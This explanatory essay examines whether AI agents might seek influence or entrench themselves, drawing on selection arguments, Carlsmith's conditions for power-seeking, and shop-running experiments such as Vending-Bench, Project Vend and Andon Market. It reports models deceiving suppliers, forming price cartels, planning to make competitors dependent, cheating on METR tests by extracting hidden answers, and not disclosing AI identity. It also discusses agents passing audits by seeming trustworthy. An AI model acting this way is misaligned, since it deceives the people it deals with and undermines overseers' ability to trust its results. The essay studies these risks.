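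Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, even if it doesn't want anything. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense because it lays its eggs in other birds' nests, though it bears them no ill will. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so much a part of a firm's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The firm is more likely to switch off the easy one, so after some years most of the surviving systems will be hard to remove. Similarly, an agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to get better results, and careless firms will copy it.

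Hendrycks expects agents to gain roles because supervision is expensive. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months or years without needing to correct it, they stop. They then give it vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. People may notice a problem too late, when agents already run power grids and financial systems and have persuaded their overseers that an off-switch makes the agents less reliable.

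His definition of selfishness makes it hard to distinguish AI replacing people from AI pursuing its own agenda. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later paper that restates the argument, counts an AI that leaves people jobless as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. By that definition, a ticket machine that puts clerks out of work is selfish. Selection could entrench hard-to-remove software in offices without producing any system with aims of its own. It favours such aims only if having them helps a system spread.

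### What a small advantage can do

How far influence-seeking spreads depends on how much it helps and on how often people catch it. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose influence-seeking agents hold 1 per cent of the positions that firms give to AI, and that they gain 10 per cent on their rivals each time firms decide which agents to keep. If their share is p, the next round changes it to

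1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p).

The first round adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the influence-seekers' share of positions, which nobody would notice. But the ratio of influence-seekers to other agents grows by a factor of 1.1 every round. After 50 rounds it has grown by a factor of about 117, and influence-seekers hold 54 per cent of the positions.

If auditors catch and remove 5 per cent of the influence-seekers in each round, the ratio grows by a factor of only 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 per round. If they remove 10 per cent, the ratio shrinks, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

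| Removed per round | Share at start | After 25 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 54% | 99% |
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

To keep influence-seekers from spreading, auditors would have to remove at least a fraction s/(1+s) of them each round, where s is the influence-seekers' advantage per round. That is about 9 per cent for an advantage of 10 per cent, and a third for an advantage of 50 per cent. If influence-seeking is a handicap, for example because it wastes effort that an honest agent would spend on the job, it dies out even without auditors.

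An average removal rate can be misleading, though. Suppose half of the influence-seekers are clumsy and auditors catch 18 per cent of them each round, but only 2 per cent of the careful half. The average starts at 10 per cent, which looks like enough to stop them from spreading. The clumsy ones disappear, but the careful ones grow by 7.8 per cent a round (1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078) and hold about 18 per cent of all positions after 50 rounds. Auditing would then favour systems that seem trustworthy, as Christiano worries. Auditors might also have to keep looking indefinitely, because training could keep producing new influence-seekers.

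Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks don't estimate the advantage or the rate of detection, so their arguments give reason to think that influence-seeking could spread, but not that it probably would.

### When a bid for power is worth it

The usual reason for thinking that influence-seeking pays is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, which Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes, is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have often moved too quickly from this idea to the conclusion that an AI would try to seize power, and he includes his own earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In his newer framework, an agent would rationally try to gain power only if it met conditions of three kinds:

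- Agency: it can make plans and carry them through, its plans actually drive what it does, and it considers plans for gaining power.
- Motivation: it cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- Incentives: its best plan for gaining power is better, by its own standards, than its best plan for behaving.

An agent with short-term aims has less reason to seek power, because power takes time to acquire. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes an agent with ten minutes to finish some code, which might benefit from extra computers but may not have time to hack into them. He expects developers to build agents that meet the conditions on agency more or less by default, because customers want agents that can run a company or manage a retirement portfolio. Such jobs also require at least fairly long-term aims, although he sees no strong commercial reason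 to build agents that care about the unlimited future.

He is less sure about incentives. They depend on how satisfied the agent is with behaving, how much it values what it could gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run.

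Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping her job is worth 60 to her, getting away with the money is worth 100, and failing is worth 0. With a 50 per cent chance of success, stealing is worth 50 on average, so she keeps her job. If her chance of success rises to 95 per cent, stealing is worth 95 on average, so she steals. But if she dislikes lying and stealing enough to take 40 off the value of success, stealing is worth only 57 at the same 95 per cent chance, and she stays honest.

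An extremely powerful AI could avoid these trade-offs. If it were almost certain to succeed, it could ignore the consequences of failure, and if it had many ways to succeed, it could pick one it didn't mind using. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover relies heavily on this level of power. A weaker agent has to worry about failing. If its only route to power involves lying to people, even a fairly crude aversion to lying might stop it. One reader complained that Carlsmith's post described the claim that takeover would be rational as an assumption, when earlier writers had argued for it as a conclusion. That is a fair point about their reasoning, but it doesn't remove the trade-offs.

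In a gradual scenario, however, an agent doesn't have to make one big bid for power. Carlsmith's framework also applies to smaller steps, such as interfering with a shutdown or gathering more resources. An agent that keeps a firm's accounts could leave its methods undocumented, which would make it expensive to replace. It would gain little but also risk little, because missing documentation looks like carelessness. An agent needs less reason to take a step like this than to attempt a coup, but the step still makes sense only if the agent cares about keeping its position for long enough. Selection could produce the same result without any planning if firms kept the systems whose methods nobody else understood.

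Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's post, argued that violent takeover has drawbacks and that people with very different values already coexist without constantly trying to overthrow each other. This is a good reason not to expect violence merely because values differ, but it is less reassuring if one side becomes much stronger, or if agents can gain influence peacefully because people keep offering them positions.

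### Breeders and markets

The main academic reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that evolution can happen outside biology. Writing in Quillette, Maarten Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in biology, and he considers instrumental convergence much more doubtful. But both argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less so when someone directs it from above. AI developers choose what to build and can discard what they don't like. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares this to how people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to become selfish or power-hungry even in a highly competitive race.

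The comparison with dog breeding works as long as breeders can see the trait they are selecting, as they can when a dog bites. An AI system that understood it was being tested might behave well only until the test ended. Developers who selected for good behaviour would then also be selecting for systems that recognise tests. Customers do some of the selecting too. A company that buys a finished agent mostly sees its price and results, and may not ask how it achieved them. But customers also drop products that embarrass them, so the market doesn't always favour ruthless agents.

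Deliberate selection could also produce aims other than long-term power. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three kinds of motivation that could do as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers want influence itself, or something that leads directly to it, such as a high score. Schemers want influence because of what they can do with it later. Kludges are mixtures of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. Developers therefore can't tell from good scores alone which kind they have trained.

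Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Redwood considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers in many ways, but still a serious concern. A system that only wants to pass its next evaluation has little reason to spend years making itself hard to replace, so it fits the Westworld scenario poorly. It would fit better if it concluded that the surest way to keep getting high scores was to control the people who award them.

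### Copies with and without shared aims

Many agents could be copies of a few models. Selection would then have fewer variants to choose from, which weakens Hendrycks' argument. But one bad choice could put the same influence-seeking policy in thousands of offices at once. The copies might cooperate if they shared a goal, but Carlsmith points out that each could want power for itself, like the clones of a selfish psychopath. Overseers could also monitor the copies' messages, and a rival company's model might stay aligned because its developers trained it differently. Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, worried that AI systems could go beyond cooperating and merge their goals. Countries that allowed this might gain an advantage over those that didn't, until a single AI controlled a whole economy.

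Copies of an AI model can fail together even if they have no aims of their own. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes how one unusual case can mislead every copy. They all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, which looks to a supervisor like agreement between independent checks. If a bank uses one copy to approve payments and another to review the approvals, the second may miss the first one's errors. The review would be just as weak against a shared agenda, but a mass failure wouldn't by itself be evidence that the copies were conspiring.

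### Telling an agenda from drift

An institution can also drift from its purpose without any hidden aim. Christiano describes this in the other half of his post, where AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure at the expense of what people care about. Police software built to reduce complaints might learn to suppress them. Christiano admits there is no clear distinction between a system that pursues a bad measure too well and one that has stopped pursuing it. Either could leave a city with few complaints and a police department that depends more on its software every year. Human institutions can drift in the same way when officials copy whatever got their colleagues promoted.

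As with Bird's booking agent, a change of task could help distinguish drift from an agenda. Suppose the city stops counting complaints and instead asks residents how safe they feel. Software that was only optimizing the old number should stop suppressing complaints, although it might find new ways to manipulate the survey. Software that wanted to keep its position would have a reason to protect it under either measure, for instance by withholding records that a replacement would need. If it kept doing this after each change, even when this lowered its score, that would be fairly strong evidence of an agenda. Handing over the records would be weaker evidence that it had no agenda, because a careful influence-seeker would also hand them over if it expected that refusing would expose it.

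## AI agents left to run a shop and a shared workspace

Running a shop is a convenient way to test AI agents for influence-seeking, because a shopkeeper controls money and stock for months. It also tests whether an agent can work independently for a long time, since most of the work is easy and the hard part is keeping track of it. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI for safety, has been giving agents shops to run since 2025, first in simulation and then in real buildings.

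### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench*, by the company's founders (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), describes a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The agent looks up wholesalers, emails them orders, sets prices and collects the cash. A second AI system stands in for the person who would fill the machine. Another writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the day of the week and the weather. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale price.

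The table gives results for four of the nine models, with five runs each, and for the one person who tried the task.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| One human | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
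| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, but in its worst run it didn't sell a single item. Most failures began when a supplier emailed a delivery date and the agent acted that morning as if the goods had already arrived, though they were due later in the day. Its attempt to restock then failed. A person would have waited a few hours, but the agents went off on tangents and rarely recovered. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and sent increasingly angry demands, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing the actions it meant to take instead of taking them.

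Backlund and Petersson concluded that the amount of text the agents had to handle couldn't be the whole explanation for their failures. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (the fragments of words that language models read) of its own history, and had to keep notes on everything else. The text stops growing once this memory is full, but seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, Sonnet by an average of 51 days. Forgetting might still have contributed, because a full memory pushes out old messages as new ones come in, although in a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less. The typical collapse started with an agent misreading an email it could still see, which is closer to poor judgement than to lost context.

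### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* moved the experiment into the company's San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic staff. It could also email Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, played the wholesaler.

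Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone wanted a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two shops that sold it. It also refused requests for harmful goods. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get it free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then wanted cubes too, and Claudius bought many and sold them at a loss.

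Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, Claudius agreed this was a problem and said it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to please. If so, training had given Claudius a lasting tendency that was wrong for the job, but the opposite of influence-seeking, since an agent that wanted resources for itself would have kept the money.

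On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It recorded a meeting with security that had never happened, said that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke, and went back to selling snacks.

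This episode is poor evidence of an agenda, although it is the one that most resembles *Westworld*. Claudius pursued no consistent goal, and the false belief lasted about a day. Anthropic doesn't know what caused it, but admits that the set-up involved some deception, such as telling Claudius that it was using email when its messages went through Slack. The episode is better evidence that an agent can fail in ways its operator neither expects nor understands, and such failures would be much more serious in a bank than in an office kitchen.

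Andon Labs was running several machines of this kind, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in to help.

### An AI manager for the AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up post from December, describes a more successful second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software to track customers, a web browser, and a stock system that always showed what it had paid for each item. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to offices in New York and London. By the end of the phase, it rarely lost money in a given week.

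Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, who set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale than discounts. Cash rejected over a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which fits the Gradient Institute's warning about copies that check each other. The most helpful change was requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other branded goods, and did well, perhaps because its job was separate from Claudius's.

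The two agents sometimes chatted all night in their shared Slack channel, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". This is the closest the agents in Project Vend came to taking up an activity of their own, since it happened repeatedly and nobody had asked for it. But they took no steps to protect their conversations, and more forceful instructions stopped most of them. Two copies of a model left alone together can fall into a habit that wastes a night's computing, but the habit isn't yet an aim that either of them works towards.

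The agents still ran the business poorly, and people could easily manipulate them. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, staff convinced it that a colleague called Mihir had been elected as the real CEO, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic then invited Wall Street Journal reporters to test an agent in their newsroom. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. One reporter had used forged board papers to suspend the CEO agent's authority.

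It would have been easier for someone to seize this business than for Claudius to keep it. That makes it less worrying that such an agent might entrench itself, but giving one an important role would still be risky, since anyone who can persuade it can use its powers. Anthropic thinks the business made a profit partly because its staff had grown tired of haggling. Claudius also had to check with a human before every purchase, and people still had to rescue the agents from awkward deals and stock the shelves.

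AI Village, which the group AI Digest started in April 2025, gives agents vaguer assignments in a shared workspace. Each agent has a computer, and they all talk in a group chat while the public watches. The first four agents were told to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could, and they raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. A later goal was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. About two dozen people came to the event in a San Francisco park, which a human volunteer hosted. The organisers set both goals, and the agents worked on them, though inefficiently. The agents could write appeals and invitations but couldn't donate or attend, so the results partly depended on people's willingness to take part.

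### Shops with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs put Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna was told to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural, and hired staff to do the physical work. It watches the shop through security cameras and gives the staff instructions on Slack.

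According to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the New York Times, the clerks earned $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance. Luna ordered candles in every size and scent, as well as 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, which it put on sale in the shop. Scheduling mistakes closed the business for several days. Luna also did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Luna told one applicant that it was an AI and had no face only after the applicant mentioned not being able to see the interviewer's face.

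In August, Luna became known as the first AI store manager to fire someone. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The delay was clearly due to lost context, since Luna applied the rule reasonably enough once reminded of it.

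Luna and Felix, one of the shop's clerks, have given different accounts of how much of the shop Luna runs. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog, Luna reported making most decisions without human input, including orders for tinned seafood and changes to the staff's shifts, and wrote that if the store failed, the failure would be its own. Felix told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI worked through a checklist. In an excerpt in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), he also describes Luna repeatedly asking him to pick up a "coaster" that was an electrical cover built into the floor. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions when they would have left the shop unattended. He still thought Luna was a decent manager because it was flexible about time off.

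Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works at the shop and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," followed by "For now." Luna has taken over many of a manager's tasks, but the company still makes the final decision on dismissals and can replace Luna at any time.

The shop has not made a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By the end of April, the shop had lost about $13,000. When a reporter from SFGate visited in September, screens in the shop showed $60,000 left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

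Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same spring, run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

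Mona later moved to a newer OpenAI model, but this didn't rescue the business. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report, a visitor in November found the food display empty. Mona had noticed during the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and had stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball, which keeps for a long time at room temperature. Customers came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. If the account is accurate, the agent treated cutting a cost of doing business as the purpose of the business. Christiano's police software makes a similar mistake when it reduces complaints by suppressing them, and neither system needs an aim of its own to fail in this way.

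Despite these losses, Andon Labs opened a waiting list in September for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a company over to agents with access to email, phones and banking. Firms may therefore give agents managerial roles before anyone has shown that the agents are good at them.

### A much better score

Simulated agents have improved far more than the real shops would suggest. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the test, which lasts a full simulated year and scores only the money in the bank at the end. This version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place with an average of $11,181.87 over five runs, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. It started each run with $500, and a run took between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The breakdowns of early 2025 therefore no longer describe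 how the best models behave in a simulation. The models still have plenty of room to improve, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, though no person has achieved this in the test.

Current AI models can run a profitable vending machine in simulation, but it is still unproven that they could do so with a real machine without human help. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 could not manage a profitable vending machine. That claim may be too broad even for real machines, because Claudius was already having profitable weeks with a weaker model in late 2025, though people approved its purchases and got it out of trouble. The two businesses with human staff were still losing money in the latest reports.

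The difference probably has several causes. Simulated customers don't forge board papers or leave when the pastries run out, and Luna ran on a cheaper model than the one that leads the table. Rent and wages also make it harder for a shop to break even than for a vending machine. A final bank balance doesn't show how much each cause contributed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines at several sites, makes the same criticism of benchmarks that report only the final result. It instead measures each part of the job at each site.

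### Ruthless, but for whom?

As the agents became more competent, they also became less scrupulous. In the Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other. They know that their rivals are AI systems but not which ones. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* summarises Andon Labs' findings. Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors to get lower prices from suppliers. It proposed or joined agreements to coordinate prices, then broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT model and one for the Chinese model Kimi. It once noted that price-fixing could violate American competition law, but later moved towards similar deals.

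Some of the behavior of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in business simulations resembles influence-seeking more closely than anything Claudius did. In an excerpt in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model plans to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." A system would entrench itself by making others depend on it, and the model came up with this plan without help. In another set of simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

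However, the goal came from the test, which instructs the agent to "do whatever it takes" to have as much money as possible after a year, and every trick served that end. Lying to a supplier was a means to an assigned goal, as was cancelling a stranger's Pilates booking, though the lying is less surprising given the instruction. Nothing in the accounts suggests that an agent set money aside for another purpose or tried to keep its machine beyond the year.

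The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because models respond to them differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and that the company found none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It also earned less than they did. This fits Hendrycks's prediction that customers who look only at results will prefer less scrupulous agents. But less scrupulous agents don't always earn more. When Opus 5 met two rivals in the Arena in July, it finished with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, and OpenAI had the much better record of keeping truces.

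A model's willingness to lie for an assigned goal should worry its developers in any case. Andon Labs could change the task, as Bird did with his booking agent, to test whether the influence-seeking would continue without the original goal. Halfway through the simulated year, it could tell Fable 5 to close the business and help its customers find other suppliers.

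## How long and how well agents work without help

The shops tested whether agents could keep going for months, but few of the decisions would have taken a person more than a few minutes. To measure how hard a single task an agent can finish, researchers mostly rely on METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The best models' time horizons rose from a few minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026.

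### How METR gets its numbers

METR first times people on the tasks it gives AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in two hours and another in eight counts as four hours long. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says that training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, takes about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

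The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from ten to twenty. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is where it crosses 80 per cent.

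If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50 per cent horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −b × log₂(t / h).

The left side is called the log-odds, and b is how far it falls each time the task doubles in length.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The log-odds of success fall from about 1.39 at 80 per cent to 0 at 50 per cent, over about 3.4 doublings in task length, so b is about 0.4. The other rows of this table are calculated from the formula as an illustration and are not METR results.

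| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The figure for a 40-hour task is extrapolated well beyond the data. METR (2026) counts only 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original set, and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of less than two hours to about 21 hours for the model's 50 per cent horizon.

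The curve falls slowly, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50 per cent success "does not address reliable performance." Opus 4.5's horizon at 80 per cent was less than a tenth of its horizon at 50 per cent. By the formula above, it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds, but that is not a serious estimate. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, Marcus is right that the 50 per cent figure is a poor guide to what someone could safely leave unchecked. METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

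The name "time horizon" can also mislead, because it measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long a model can act alone. A model with a two-hour horizon may be unable to work alone for two hours, or may work for much longer. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. A long task in METR's sense might be repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals another fault, so whoever does it has to remember what they have already tried.

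A model with a 50 per cent success rate may have much better odds on some tasks than on others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with some failures but not others.

### Where the measurements stop working

METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, and the first four rows below come from that version. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and its data file then listed Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

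| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
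| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The rise is far too large to be noise, but its speed is less certain. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR calculated that since 2024 it has doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks also raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

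The measurements become much less certain at the upper end. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the expanded set take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder, five tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR's David Rein told people worried about the result for Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

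When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated these runs. If a model cheats on many of the longest tasks, counting those runs as successes leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR considered none of these values reliable and did not think Sol was far ahead of other leading models.

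Sol used its exploits to score better on the task it had been given, so by the definitions used here they were a means to an assigned goal. But they reduce how much an operator can delegate, because a company that receives a finished program from such an agent still has to check whether the program works or only passes the tests.

METR has since turned to other tasks. In September, METR (2026) used five in its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and in another the model judged a set of conceptual arguments. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's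 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

### Catching mistakes

An agent that does a whole job has to get many things right in a row. Suppose a job consists of 12 tasks, and the agent has an 80 per cent chance of success at each. If a single failure ruins the job, and failures are independent, the agent finishes about 7 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 12). If it catches and repairs 90 per cent of its failures, its success rate per task rises to 98 per cent, and it finishes the job about 78 per cent of the time.

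| Success at first attempt | No failures repaired | Half repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% | 7% | 61% |
| 80% | 7% | 28% | 78% |
| 90% | 28% | 54% | 89% |

On long jobs, an agent that corrects its mistakes can be more useful than a more accurate one that doesn't check its work. An agent that gets only 60 per cent of its tasks right at first, but fixes nine tenths of its failures, finishes the job more than twice as often as one that gets 90 per cent right and never notices a mistake.

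METR's curve suggests that agents already recover from some of their mistakes. Opus 4.5 has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person 27 minutes. Twelve such tasks would take a person about five and a half hours, and without any repairs Opus 4.5 would complete all twelve only 7 per cent of the time. But on METR's curve, it has about a 48 per cent chance of completing a single task of that length. To match that rate on the twelve tasks, it would have to repair about 70 per cent of its failures. The comparison is rough, because a long task is not just a series of short ones, and because failures concentrated in a few kinds of work would spoil fewer series than failures spread evenly. Still, Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and adaptability to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

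The early Vending-Bench agents couldn't recover from their mistakes, so a single misread delivery date could end the business. Project Vend did better partly because people fixed some of the agent's mistakes, and that part of the improvement doesn't count as long independent action.

Repair also requires that the agent can tell something went wrong and that the mistake is reversible, and the arithmetic doesn't account for either condition. Bird's booking agent, for example, couldn't undo its cancellation.

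### Whole jobs

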